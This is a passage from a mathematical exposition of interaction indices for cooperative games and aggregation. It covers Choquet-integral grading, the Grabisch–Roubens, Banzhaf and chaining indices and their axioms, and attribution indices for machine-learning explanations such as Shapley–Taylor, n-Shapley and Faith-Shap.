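| All-rounder | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 | 14.9 |

The science student comes first despite a weak mark in literature. Changing the weights doesn't help as long as the two sciences have equal weights and literature has less. Marichal, in *Aggregation Functions for Multicriteria Decision Aid*, shows why. If the weights are $w_M$, $w_P$ and $w_L$, the all-rounder's lead over the science student is

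$$-4w_M - w_P + 5w_L = 5(w_L - w_M),$$

which is positive only if literature counts for more than mathematics.

Grabisch solves this by giving weights to groups of subjects as well. Mathematics and physics have 0.45 each and literature has 0.3, which keeps the ratio 3:3:2. Mathematics and physics together have only 0.5, since students who are good at one are usually good at the other. Literature together with either science has 0.9, more than the sum of their separate weights, because the school wants to reward this rarer combination. All three subjects together have weight 1.

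To turn these weights into a grade, Grabisch uses the Choquet integral, which starts with the student's lowest mark and adds each step up to the next mark, multiplied by the weight of the subjects in which the student reaches that next mark. We can check the published grades directly:

$$10 + 6(0.5) + 2(0.45) = 13.9,$$
$$10 + 2(0.9) + 6(0.3) = 13.6,$$
$$14 + 1(0.9) = 14.9.$$

The all-rounder now comes first. The Shapley value of literature is

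$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.417,$$

and mathematics and physics each have 7/24, or about 0.292. Grabisch multiplies these by 3, so that the average subject scores 1, and reports 1.251 and 0.876. The exact figures are 1.25 and 0.875, so he seems to have rounded before multiplying. Literature has the lowest weight by itself but the highest Shapley value. A school that wanted science to matter more might not be happy with that, although the two sciences together still have 7/12.

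The pair indices also match the published ones:

| Pair | Joint difference without the third subject | Joint difference with the third subject | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | $0.5 - 0.45 - 0.45 = -0.40$ | $1 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.3 = -0.50$ | −0.45 |
| Literature and either science | $0.9 - 0.45 - 0.3 = 0.15$ | $1 - 0.5 - 0.9 + 0.45 = 0.05$ | 0.10 |

The index of all three subjects is −0.1. Adding literature makes the two sciences slightly closer substitutes, and adding the second science makes literature and the first science less complementary.

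### How the index affects a grade

Two extreme cases with two subjects show how interaction works in the Choquet integral. If neither subject has any weight alone, the weights form the unanimity game $u_{12}$, the index is 1, and the grade is the lower of the two marks. If each subject alone already has weight 1, the weights form game D, the index is −1, and the grade is the higher mark.

If no coalition of three or more subjects has a dividend, we can separate these effects for any number of subjects. Grabisch and Labreuche give the grade for marks $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as

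$$\sum_{I_{ij} > 0} I_{ij} \min(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{I_{ij} < 0} |I_{ij}| \max(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{i} \Big( \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} |I_{ij}| \Big) x_i.$$

A positive index therefore puts weight on the lower of two marks, so a student needs to do well in both subjects. A negative index puts weight on the higher mark, so one good result is enough. The remaining weight goes to the individual subjects. All the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

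The school's weights don't quite meet the condition, because the three subjects together have a dividend of −0.1, but the formula is still a good approximation. It puts weight 0.45 on the higher of the two science marks, 0.1 on the lower of literature and mathematics, and 0.1 on the lower of literature and physics. It also puts 0.317 on literature by itself and 0.017 on each science by itself. The resulting grades are 13.83, 13.67 and 14.88, all within 0.07 of the exact ones.

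Other weights produce the same ranking. Marichal gives the sciences 0.35 each and literature 0.3, with 0.6 for the two sciences together and 0.8 for literature with either science. The index of mathematics and physics is then −0.2, less than half as strong as before. Literature and mathematics have an index of 0.05, the average of 0.15 without physics and −0.05 with it, so they are now complements only without physics. The ranking of three students therefore does not determine how strongly the subjects interact, or even whether two subjects are always complements.

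The index measures the effect of the joint weight the school chose, so we can't compute it from the students' marks either. Marichal distinguishes correlation between two subjects, which appears in the marks, from substitutability, which is the decision maker's opinion about whether success in one subject is nearly as good as success in both. The school chose a low joint weight for mathematics and physics because the two are correlated, but the index would be the same if the next class had completely uncorrelated marks.

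Grabisch and Labreuche also describe a university director whose preferences no weighted mean can represent. The director compares applicants by their marks in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among applicants with 16 in mathematics, the director prefers 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to 13 in statistics and 7 in languages. Among applicants with 6 in mathematics, the director prefers 13 and 7, because the director wants someone weak in mathematics to at least be good at statistics. In a weighted mean, the mathematics mark adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison, so it can't reverse the order.

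The Choquet integral can represent both preferences. If we use Grabisch's school weights, with statistics in place of physics and languages in place of literature, the applicants with 16 in mathematics score 12.25 and 11.35, which ranks them as the director wants. Those with 6 in mathematics tie at 9.6. Lowering the joint weight of statistics and languages from 0.9 to 0.8 breaks the tie in favor of the better statistician, 9.5 to 9.3, and leaves the first two scores unchanged.

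## The axioms behind the interaction index

The interaction index averages joint differences, which can be weighted in many ways. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition of outsiders the same weight, while the Grabisch–Roubens index gives every coalition size the same total weight. In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens showed that theirs is the only index that satisfies a set of five axioms.

### The theorem of 1999

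One of the axioms compares two smaller games that both leave out a player $j$. In $v^{-j}$ she is absent, and in $v^{+j}$ she is always present, so a coalition $T$ of the other players is worth what it adds to her:

$$v^{-j}(T) = v(T), \qquad v^{+j}(T) = v(T \cup j) - v(j), \qquad T \subseteq N \setminus j.$$

The axioms for an index $I_S(v)$ are:

- **Linearity:** the index is linear in the game.
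- **Symmetry:** renaming the players renames the indices and changes nothing else.
- **Dummy player:** a dummy player gets her own worth, and any larger group that contains her gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the indices of the single players add up to $v(N)$.
- **Recursion:** for a group $S$ of two or more players and any member $j$,

$$I_S(v) = I_{S \setminus j}(v^{+j}) - I_{S \setminus j}(v^{-j}).$$

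The recursive axiom defines the interaction of a coalition $S$ as the interaction of the members other than $j$ when $j$ is present, minus their interaction when $j$ is absent, where $j$ is any member of $S$. For a pair, this is how much one player's presence changes the other's value.

We can check it for players 1 and 2 in game C, three-player majority. If player 2 is always present, either player 1 or player 3 can complete the majority alone, so they are substitutes, as in game D, and player 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If player 2 is absent, a majority requires both players 1 and 3, and player 1 again gets 1/2. The index is therefore $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$, as before.

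### What each axiom adds to the formula

Linearity alone allows the index to be any weighted sum of worths, $\sum_T a_T\, v(T)$. For a pair in a five-player game, that leaves 31 coefficients to choose.

The dummy axiom turns this sum into a sum of joint differences. Suppose that $S$ has at least two members and that one of them, $i$, is a null player. Then $T$ and $T \cup i$ always have the same worth, and the index must be zero whatever those worths are. This is possible only if $a_{T \cup i} = -a_T$. Adding any member of $S$ to a coalition therefore reverses the sign of its coefficient, which is exactly the pattern of signs in $\Delta_S v(T)$. We get

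$$I_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T\, \Delta_S v(T),$$

with one weight for each coalition of outsiders, or 8 weights for our pair. Symmetry makes the weight depend only on the size of the coalition, which leaves 4.

The axioms other than recursion don't require the weights of larger groups to be positive, or even nonzero. A rule that gives each player her Shapley value and every larger group zero satisfies them all.

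To see what recursion adds, write $p^s_t(n)$ for the weight that a group of $s$ among $n$ players gives to an outside coalition of size $t$. If we put the formula into both sides of the recursive axiom, the right side contains $\Delta_{S \setminus j} v(T \cup j) - \Delta_{S \setminus j} v(T)$, which is $\Delta_S v(T)$. The weights must then satisfy

$$p^s_t(n) = p^{s-1}_t(n-1) = \dots = p^1_t(n-s+1).$$

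A group of $s$ among $n$ players therefore has the same weights as a single player among $n-s+1$. Efficiency makes the single player's weights those of the Shapley value, so

$$p^s_t(n) = \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}.$$

If we replace efficiency with 2-efficiency, under which merging two players leaves their total value unchanged, single players get their Banzhaf values instead. Recursion then gives every outside coalition the weight $1/2^{n-s}$, and the result is the Banzhaf interaction index.

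The Banzhaf index can also be characterized without recursion. *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses another theorem from the 1999 paper, which extends 2-efficiency to groups. If $i$ and $j$ merge, the index of the merged player together with a group $R$ must be $I_{R \cup i} + I_{R \cup j}$. Only the Banzhaf index satisfies this axiom along with linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the requirement that the index of the set of all players equal its dividend. The Shapley interaction index fails the extended axiom in the four-player unanimity game, where every pair has an index of 1/3. After two players merge, the merged player and either remaining player have an index of 1/2, but the axiom requires 2/3.

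The derivation also clarifies an objection in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024), which studies games where every coalition either wins or loses. The index of three players changes sign as the coalitions they need get larger, which is a problem for anyone who wants the sign to show whether a group cooperates or competes. The index is 1 if any one of the three is enough to win, −2 if it takes two, as in game C, and 1 again if it takes all three. Recursion doesn't cause these changes, because with no outsiders, linearity and the dummy axiom already make the index a fixed multiple of the joint difference. Anyone who wants to avoid the sign changes has to give up one of those two axioms.

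### An equivalent axiom with merged players

Roubens and Grabisch also gave a second recursive axiom, which uses the merge value. Lange and Grabisch (2011), in *New axiomatizations of the Shapley interaction index for bi-capacities*, explain the idea for a pair. The value of $i$ and $j$ as one player should depend on what each is worth without the other, and on how they interact. If they help each other, the merged player should be worth more than those two values together, and if they get in each other's way, it should be worth less. This suggests

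$$M_{ij}(v) = \phi_i(v^{-j}) + \phi_j(v^{-i}) + I_{ij}(v).$$

In game C, the merged pair is worth 1, and each player is worth 1/2 without the other, so the index is again 0.

The gain from merging instead subtracts the two players' values in the full game, which is why players 1 and 2 in game A gain nothing by merging but have an index of 1.

For larger groups, the merge value of $S$ must equal the sum of the indices of all its non-empty subsets, each computed with the rest of $S$ absent. In game C, the merge value of all three players is 1. Each player alone contributes 0, and each pair contributes 1 when the third player is absent, so the index of the triple is $1 - 3 = -2$. González-Ortega, Molina and Tejada (2026), in *Myerson Interaction Index*, solve this relation for the index:

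$$I_S(v) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq K \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-k}\, M_K(v^{-(S \setminus K)}),$$

where $v^{-(S \setminus K)}$ is the game without the other members of $S$. The index is thus the joint difference we would get by replacing worths with merge values. As Ridaoui and colleagues note, the two recursive axioms are equivalent given linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

### How much of the work recursion does

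If we know each individual player's value in every game, the first recursive axiom determines the index of every pair, then of every triple, and so on. For three players $i$, $j$ and $k$, the index is player $i$'s value when $j$ and $k$ are both present, minus her value when only $j$ is present, minus her value when only $k$ is present, plus her value when neither is. With player 1 as $i$ in game C, this gives $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$.

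We did not use linearity, symmetry or the dummy axiom in that calculation. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the theorem needs them only to determine the values of single players. They call the recursive axiom technical and "tailor-made". *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports a similar criticism, that the recursive axiom's only purpose is to make the index unique.

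The same procedure also extends values that have little to do with Shapley's. If we value each player at $v(i)$, the index of a pair is

$$\big[v(ij) - v(j)\big] - v(i) = m(ij),$$

and continuing to larger groups gives all the dividends. If we value each player at $v(N) - v(N \setminus i)$, the index of each group is its joint difference with all the outsiders present.

Recursion does rule out some values, because the result must not depend on which member we remove first. Suppose player 1 takes twice as large a share as each player she divides a dividend with. In game B, the three-player unanimity game, if player 2 is always present, player 1 divides the unit with player 3 and gets 2/3. If player 1 is always present instead, player 2 divides the unit with player 3 and gets 1/2. Neither gets anything if the other is absent, so the index of $\{1,2\}$ would have to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

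Still, I think the criticism is mostly right. The recursive axiom assumes that interaction is a difference between values with and without a player, so the theorem gives someone who doubts this no independent reason to accept it.

### Probabilistic interaction indices

Fujimoto and colleagues start from a wider class of indices and narrow it down without recursion. One of their axioms requires the index of a dummy partnership to equal its worth, and the index of any larger group that contains it to be zero. A dummy partnership is a partnership that adds exactly its own worth to every coalition of outsiders. The pair $\{1,2\}$ is a dummy partnership in game A but only a partnership in game B, where its contribution depends on player 3.

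They also require an index to be non-negative wherever the corresponding joint differences are. No single player may get a negative value in a monotone game, and no group of two to $k$ players may get a negative index in a $k$-monotone game. Additivity can then replace linearity, because an additive index already respects multiplication by fractions, and non-negativity extends this to every other real number by bounding it between fractions.

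These axioms characterize the probabilistic interaction indices:

$$I_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T\, \Delta_S v(T), \qquad p_T \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T = 1.$$

Each index is the expected joint difference when the group joins a random coalition of outsiders. The weights add up to 1 because $S$ is a dummy partnership in $u_S$, where its joint difference is 1 at every coalition of outsiders. They are non-negative because, for each $T$, Fujimoto and colleagues construct an $s$-monotone game in which the joint difference of $S$ is 1 at $T$ and 0 everywhere else, so the index in that game is $p_T$.

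If we add symmetry, we can again draw a probability $x$ from some distribution and let each outsider join with that probability. As with the generalized semivalues, each group size has its own distribution, and the axioms so far don't connect the distribution for pairs to the one for single players. The recursion axiom made that connection, and there is more than one way to replace it.

### Partnerships instead of recursion

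The replacement that leads back to the Grabisch–Roubens index is reduced-partnership consistency. If $P$ is a partnership, its index must equal the value of the single player who replaces it in the merged game:

$$I_P(v) = I_{[P]}(v_{[P]}).$$

This is the condition that led to the merge value, but here it applies to an index of interaction, so we need a reason to treat a partnership's interaction as its value. The reason is that the joint difference of a partnership is its marginal contribution. In

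$$\Delta_P v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq P} (-1)^{p-l}\, v(T \cup L),$$

every term except the one for $L = P$ contains $v(T)$, because part of a partnership adds nothing. The signs of all the terms add up to zero, so the signs of those with $v(T)$ add up to −1. Therefore

$$\Delta_P v(T) = v(T \cup P) - v(T).$$

The axiom applies only to partnerships, but it determines the weights for every group. In game B, merging players 1 and 2 leaves a two-player unanimity game, so the index of the pair must be 1/2. Their joint difference is 0 without player 3 and 1 with player 3, so the coalition $\{3\}$ must have weight 1/2. The weights add up to 1, so the empty coalition also has weight 1/2. By linearity and symmetry, these are the weights for every pair in every three-player game. They also apply in game C, where $\{1,2\}$ isn't a partnership, and give an index of $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$. For larger games, Fujimoto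 and colleagues use the same argument with the unanimity games $u_{S \cup T}$, in which $S$ is always a partnership.

They also show that recursion and reduced-partnership consistency are equivalent given linearity, symmetry and the dummy partnership axiom. So the new theorem doesn't narrow the possibilities any further, but its assumptions are easier to judge. Without the other axioms, reduced-partnership consistency puts no restriction on the indices of pairs in game C, whereas recursion determines them once we know the values of single players.

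Lange and Grabisch encountered this difference when they extended the index to bi-capacities, in which a criterion can count for an option, against it or not at all. Recursion was enough to extend a value for single criteria to all the cases they needed. But reduced-partnership consistency left some indices undetermined, and they had to strengthen several other axioms as well.

González-Ortega and colleagues use a stronger form of consistency for games on networks. They apply the Shapley interaction index to a game in which a coalition is worth the sum of the worths of its connected pieces. Suppose players 2 and 3 can produce one unit together, but can communicate only through player 1, who is otherwise a null player. All three are needed to produce the unit, so the game becomes $u_{123}$. The index of $\{2,3\}$ falls from 1 to 1/2, while that of $\{1,2\}$ rises from 0 to 1/2.

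Under their stronger axiom, when a partnership is necessary for anyone to produce anything, merging its members does not change its interaction with outsiders. If a player is necessary to connect the partnership, she can count as a member too. Their fairness axiom requires that removing a link between $i$ and $j$ change the index of $S \cup i$ by as much as that of $S \cup j$. In the example, removing the link between players 1 and 2 makes production impossible, and the indices of $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ both fall by 1/2.

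### The chaining index

In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens extend the Shapley value using random arrival orders instead of treating a partnership as one player. For each order, we wait until the last member of $S$ has arrived and take the joint difference of $S$ at the set of outsiders already there. We then average over all orders. The name comes from the chain of growing coalitions that each order produces.

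In game C, player 3 arrives after both player 1 and player 2 in a third of the orders. The joint difference of players 1 and 2 is 1 in those orders and −1 in the rest, so their chaining index is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For a single player, both the procedure and the Grabisch–Roubens index give the Shapley value. One extension of the Shapley value can therefore show an interaction between two players when another shows none.

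Fujimoto and colleagues characterize the chaining index with the partnership-allocation axiom, the same assumption that led to the chaining value: a partnership gets a multiple of one member's value that depends only on its size. With Shapley values for single players, that multiple is the size itself. In the game $u_T$, where $T$ contains $S$, the group $S$ is a partnership and each of its members gets $1/t$, so the index of $S$ is $s/t$. By linearity,

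$$I^{\text{ch}}_S(v) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{s}{t}\, m(T).$$

For $\{1,2\}$ in game C, this is $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, as before.

The Grabisch–Roubens index fails the partnership-allocation axiom because the multiple changes from game to game. A pair has twice the value of one member in $u_{12}$, but only 3/2 times the value in $u_{123}$, where the pair gets $1/2$ and each member gets $1/3$. Under the Banzhaf value, each member of $S$ gets $1/2^{t-1}$ in $u_T$ and the merged group gets $1/2^{t-s}$, so the multiple is always $2^{s-1}$. The Banzhaf interaction index therefore satisfies both axioms, and either one determines it once 2-efficiency has fixed the values of single players.

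Kępczyński and Skibski derive the weights $s/t$ from a different set of axioms, including Group Proportionality, which requires a group of $s$ players to get $s/n$ when all $n$ players are necessary. The two extensions of the Shapley value are easy to confuse, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* gives the formula for the chaining index as that of the Shapley interaction index.

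### Why the two indices disagree

Marichal and Roubens also connect the chaining index to the potential, a function that assigns one number to each game so that a player's Shapley value is the drop in that number when she leaves. For a pair, their formula reduces to

$$I^{\text{ch}}_{ij}(v) = 2\big[\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v^{-j})\big].$$

The bracket is how much Shapley value $i$ loses when $j$ leaves the game, and $j$ loses the same amount when $i$ leaves. The chaining index of a pair is therefore the sum of the two players' effects on each other's Shapley values. In game C, player 1's Shapley value is 1/3 when player 2 takes part and 1/2 when she doesn't. Each player lowers the other's value by 1/6, so the index is −1/3.

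The recursive axiom also compares player 1's value with and without player 2, but in that comparison player 2 is either absent or present from the start. For the chaining index, player 2 is an ordinary player who may arrive before or after player 1.

If we subtract the gain from merging from the second recursive axiom's formula for a pair, the merge value cancels and the chaining index is left. So for any two players,

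$$I_{ij}(v) = I^{\text{ch}}_{ij}(v) + G_{ij}(v).$$

In game C, players 1 and 2 lower each other's values by a total of 1/3 as separate players, but they would gain 1/3 by merging. The Grabisch–Roubens index is the sum of these two effects, −1/3 + 1/3 = 0. In game B, the chaining index is 2/3 and merging would lower the pair's combined value by 1/6, so the Grabisch–Roubens index is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

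The same thing happens when $n$ people have one vote each and a bill needs more than one vote but fewer than $n$. The Grabisch–Roubens index of every pair is zero. The chaining index is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n-1}\right) = -\frac{2}{n(n-1)},$$

however many votes the bill needs. With 100 voters, that is about −0.0002. Every voter slightly reduces the power of every other, which is true, but the number doesn't show that two voters can also need each other.

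Null players distort the chaining value but not the chaining index, which is zero for any group of two or more players that includes a null player. I would use the chaining index to find out how two players affect each other's Shapley values. The Grabisch–Roubens index is better if the two might act as one player, or if we want to give equal weight to every possible number of outsiders.

### No outsiders, or all of them

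Two other indices in the same family involve no averaging. Fujimoto and colleagues obtain the dividend $m(S)$, which they call the internal interaction index, by requiring that the index of $S$ stay the same when we remove all players outside $S$ from the game. The external interaction index comes from requiring that we measure interaction with all those players present.

| Index | Axioms that pick it out | Weight of $m(T)$ with $k$ outsiders | $\{1,2\}$ in B | $\{1,2\}$ in C |
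|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabisch–Roubens | efficiency, reduced-partnership consistency | $1/(k+1)$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 2-efficiency, either partnership axiom | $1/2^k$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chaining | efficiency, partnership allocation | $s/(s+k)$ | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Internal | no outsiders present | 1 if $k = 0$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| External | all outsiders present | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All five indices give $\{1,2\}$ a value of 1 in game A and −1 in game D, because the pair's joint difference is the same for every coalition of outsiders. In game C the joint difference changes sign, and the five indices range from 1 to −1. The axioms they share don't determine which index is right, since that depends on how many outsiders we expect to be there.

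Efficiency, where it appears in the table, applies only to single players. In game C, the Grabisch–Roubens index is 1/3 for each player, 0 for each pair and −2 for all three, which adds up to −1, although $v(N) = 1$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* argues that this is no problem if the aim is to divide $v(N)$ among the players. Their Shapley values already do that, and it would make no sense to give players 1 and 2 a share each and then another share as a pair. But if we want to divide $v(N)$ among the groups, the indices of all groups have to add up to $v(N)$. Of the five indices in the table, only the dividends do so in every game.

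## Interaction indices whose terms add up to the total

In game C, three-player majority, the Grabisch–Roubens indices of all the groups add up to −1, although $v(N) = 1$. The dividends add up to $v(N)$, but there is one for each of the $2^n - 1$ groups, which is over a million for a sentence of 20 words. If we stop at pairs, the dividends add up to 3 instead of 1, because each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1 and we leave out the triple's dividend of −2.

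Several newer indices assign numbers only to groups of up to $k$ players, where we choose $k$, called the order. These numbers add up to $v(N)$.

### Dividing up a prediction

Researchers developed most of these indices to explain the output of machine-learning models. The players are the model's inputs, such as the words of a film review, and $v(S)$ is the change in the output when the model receives the words in $S$ instead of none. An explanation divides $v(N)$, the effect of the whole text, among the words and their combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive without the other.

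If an index's terms add up to $v(N)$, we can read each one as a share of the output. We can't read the Grabisch–Roubens index this way. In the unanimity game $u_N$, each pair has an index of $1/(n-1)$, so the pairs' indices add up to $n/2$, although the output is 1. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object that this inflation depends on how many players interact, so there is no simple way to correct for it. They also found that in majority games, the total over all groups grows without limit as players join, and its sign alternates.

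The Shapley values of single players already add up to $v(N)$, so an index that keeps them can add up to $v(N)$ only if its terms for larger groups sum to zero. In the two-player game $u_{12}$, the pair would then get zero, although neither player can earn anything alone. An index that adds up to $v(N)$ and also shows this interaction has to give the single players less in total than their Shapley values.

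Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that three of the new indices agree when no coalition of more than $k$ players has a nonzero dividend. In that case, each index gives every group its own dividend. The three indices differ only in how they distribute the dividends of larger coalitions.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues give those dividends to the groups of exactly $k$ players:

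$$I^{\text{ST}}_S(v) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } s < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \binom{t}{k}^{-1} m(T) & \text{if } s = k. \end{cases}$$

A coalition of more than $k$ players splits its dividend equally among its subsets of size $k$, and smaller groups get none of it. In game C at order 2, each single player gets 0. The three pairs share the triple's dividend of −2 equally, so each gets $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, and the total is 1.

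The axioms include linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, as before. Efficiency now requires the numbers for all groups of up to $k$ players to add up to $v(N)$. The new axiom, interaction distribution, requires that in the game $u_T$, any group of fewer than $k$ players that is a proper subset of $T$ gets zero.

These axioms determine the formula. By linearity, it is enough to find the index for the games $u_T$. The dummy axiom gives zero to every group with a member outside $T$. If $T$ has fewer than $k$ players, the interaction distribution axiom gives zero to its proper subsets, so $T$ gets 1. If $T$ has $k$ players or more, only its subsets of size $k$ can have nonzero values, and symmetry makes those values equal.

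The index for a pair can also be computed by taking the joint difference at the set of players who arrive before both members, then averaging over all arrival orders. In game C, player 3 arrives before players 1 and 2 in a third of the orders, so the index is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = 1/3$. The chaining index instead uses the other players who arrive before the last member of the pair, which gives −1/3. For any pair, the Grabisch–Roubens index is the average of these two indices, so here it is 0.

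The name comes from the Taylor series. If all players turn up with the same probability $x$, the expected worth rises from 0 at $x=0$ to $v(N)$ at $x=1$. Dhamdhere and colleagues expand it around $x=0$ and get

$$v(N) = \sum_{0 < s < k} m(S) + \sum_{s = k} \int_0^1 k(1-x)^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial^k F}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_k}}(x, \dots, x)\, dx,$$

where $F$ is the multilinear extension and $i_1, \dots, i_k$ are the members of $S$. The terms of the first sum are the indices of the smaller groups, and the integrals, which make up the remainder of the series, are the indices of the groups of size $k$. For a pair at order 2, the integral is twice the average complementarity $\psi$ of Flores and colleagues.

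Dhamdhere and colleagues think that zeros for single players suit a majority game, because nobody can achieve anything alone. But game B, where all three players are necessary, has the same order-2 Shapley–Taylor indices: 0 for each player and 1/3 for each pair. At this order, whenever players are interchangeable and worth nothing alone, each player gets 0 and the pairs share $v(N)$ equally, whatever the coalitions of intermediate size are worth.

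### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg keep the Grabisch–Roubens index for groups of size $k$ and correct the smaller groups. They call the results n-Shapley values, with $n$ for the order, which is $k$ here. Their recursive definition amounts to

$$\Phi^k_S(v) = \sum_{\substack{T \supseteq S \\ t \leq k}} B_{t-s}\, I_T(v),$$

where $B_0, B_1, B_2, \dots$ are again the Bernoulli numbers $1, -1/2, 1/6$ and so on. Without the limit on the size of $T$, the sum gives the dividends. The n-Shapley values therefore run from the Shapley values at order 1 to the dividends at order $n$.

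At order 2, the pairs keep their indices and each player gives up half of every index she shares:

$$\Phi^2_i(v) = \phi_i(v) - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}(v).$$

This keeps the total at $v(N)$, because the total amount subtracted from the two members of a pair equals the amount added for the pair. Moving to order 3 adds each triple's index once, subtracts half of it from each of the triple's three pairs, and adds a sixth of it to each of the triple's three members. The net change is $1 - 3/2 + 1/2 = 0$.

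In game C at order 2, each pair gets 0 and each player keeps 1/3. At order 3, the terms are the dividends. Each player gets $1/3 + \tfrac{1}{6}(-2) = 0$, each pair gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 1$, and the triple gets −2.

The correction can make individual players' values negative even in a monotone game, where no player ever lowers the worth of a coalition. In game B at order 2, each pair gets 1/2 and each player gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already raised this objection, using a model with three yes-or-no inputs and the output $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$. They give the corrected value of each input as $1 - c/3$. Their formula actually gives $1 - c/6$, which still supports the objection but moves the sign change from $c = 3$ to $c = 6$.

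A low order can also leave out most of what a model does. Bordt and von Luxburg computed n-Shapley values of increasing order for a random forest that predicts people's income, and found that the forest relied on interactions among very many variables. The single and pair effects for such a model still add up to the prediction, but they include the effects of much larger groups.

### Faith-Shap

Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar start from another property of the Shapley value in *Faith-Shap*. Suppose we want to approximate the worth of every coalition by adding up one number per member. We can't usually match all the worths with only $n$ numbers, so we look for the best fit. If the fit must be exact for $N$, and each other non-empty coalition $S$ has the weight

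$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

then the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap keeps these weights but uses a number for every group of up to $k$ players. It approximates $v(S)$ by the sum of the numbers for all such groups inside $S$, and minimizes

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subsetneq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{\substack{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S \\ t \leq k}} I_T \Big)^2,$$

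again with an exact fit for $N$. Tsai and colleagues considered other ways to weight the coalitions too. They proved that only Faith-Shap is the best fit under some such weights and also satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency for groups and the axiom that a group with a null player gets zero.

In terms of dividends, the solution is

$$I^{\text{F}}_S(v) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\, \frac{s}{k+s} \binom{k}{s} \sum_{\substack{T \supsetneq S \\ t > k}} \frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\, m(T).$$

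For game C at order 2, this gives each player $0 - \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}(-2) = 1/3$ and each pair $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$, the same as the n-Shapley values. With three players, the two indices always agree at order 2.

The Faith-Shap fit gives a single player a worth of 1/3 instead of 0 and a pair 2/3 instead of 1, so it is off by 1/3 for each of these six coalitions. The Shapley–Taylor numbers are exact for single players but give a pair 1/3 instead of 1. Their total squared error is 4/3, twice that of Faith-Shap.

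Tsai and colleagues compare the indices in a game with 11 people who work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A team of $s \geq 2$ people achieves $s$, minus $p$ for each pair in the team, because any two people may fail to cooperate. We would therefore expect about 1 for each person and about $-p$ for each pair. At order 2, the results are:

| Index | Person, $p = 0.1$ | Pair, $p = 0.1$ | Person, $p = 0.2$ | Pair, $p = 0.2$ |
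|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |

Faith-Shap comes closest by far, but the example favors it because every coalition's worth is exactly a sum of single and pair terms, except for the 11 people on their own. A least-squares fit is therefore unlikely to be far off. In game C, no such sum comes close to the coalitions' worths, and Faith-Shap gives every pair 0 even though any pair can win.

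### Joint Shapley values

Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, also make the numbers add up, but they measure what a group contributes and not how its members interact. Their formula uses the same contributions as the merge value, the Shapley value of a group that we treat as one player:

$$J_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} q_t \big[ v(T \cup S) - v(T) \big].$$

The weights $q_t$ come from a new arrival process, in which every group of one to $k$ remaining players is equally likely to arrive next. With three players and $k = 2$, six groups can arrive first, so $q_0 = 1/6$. If one player has arrived, three groups can arrive next, so $q_1 = 1/6 \cdot 1/3 = 1/18$. In the same way, $q_2 = 5/18$.

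In game C, the joint Shapley value gives each player $2q_1 = 1/9$, because a player contributes only when exactly one other player is present. It gives each pair $q_0 + q_1 = 2/9$, because a pair always contributes 1. The three players and three pairs get $3/9 + 6/9 = 1$ in total. The merge value of each pair is 1, because its weights for each group add up to 1. Under the joint Shapley value, the values of all groups must add up to $v(N)$, so the weights for a pair add up to only 2/9.

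Harris and colleagues extend Shapley's axioms from players to groups. A group that adds nothing to any coalition of outsiders gets zero, whatever its members can do separately. For example, two radio stations on the same frequency might each reach one listener when broadcasting alone but none when both broadcast. Together they are worth nothing, so the pair's joint Shapley value is 0, while its Grabisch–Roubens index is −2. Another axiom requires two groups, even of different sizes, to get the same value if they add the same to every coalition that both can join and nothing to any other coalition.

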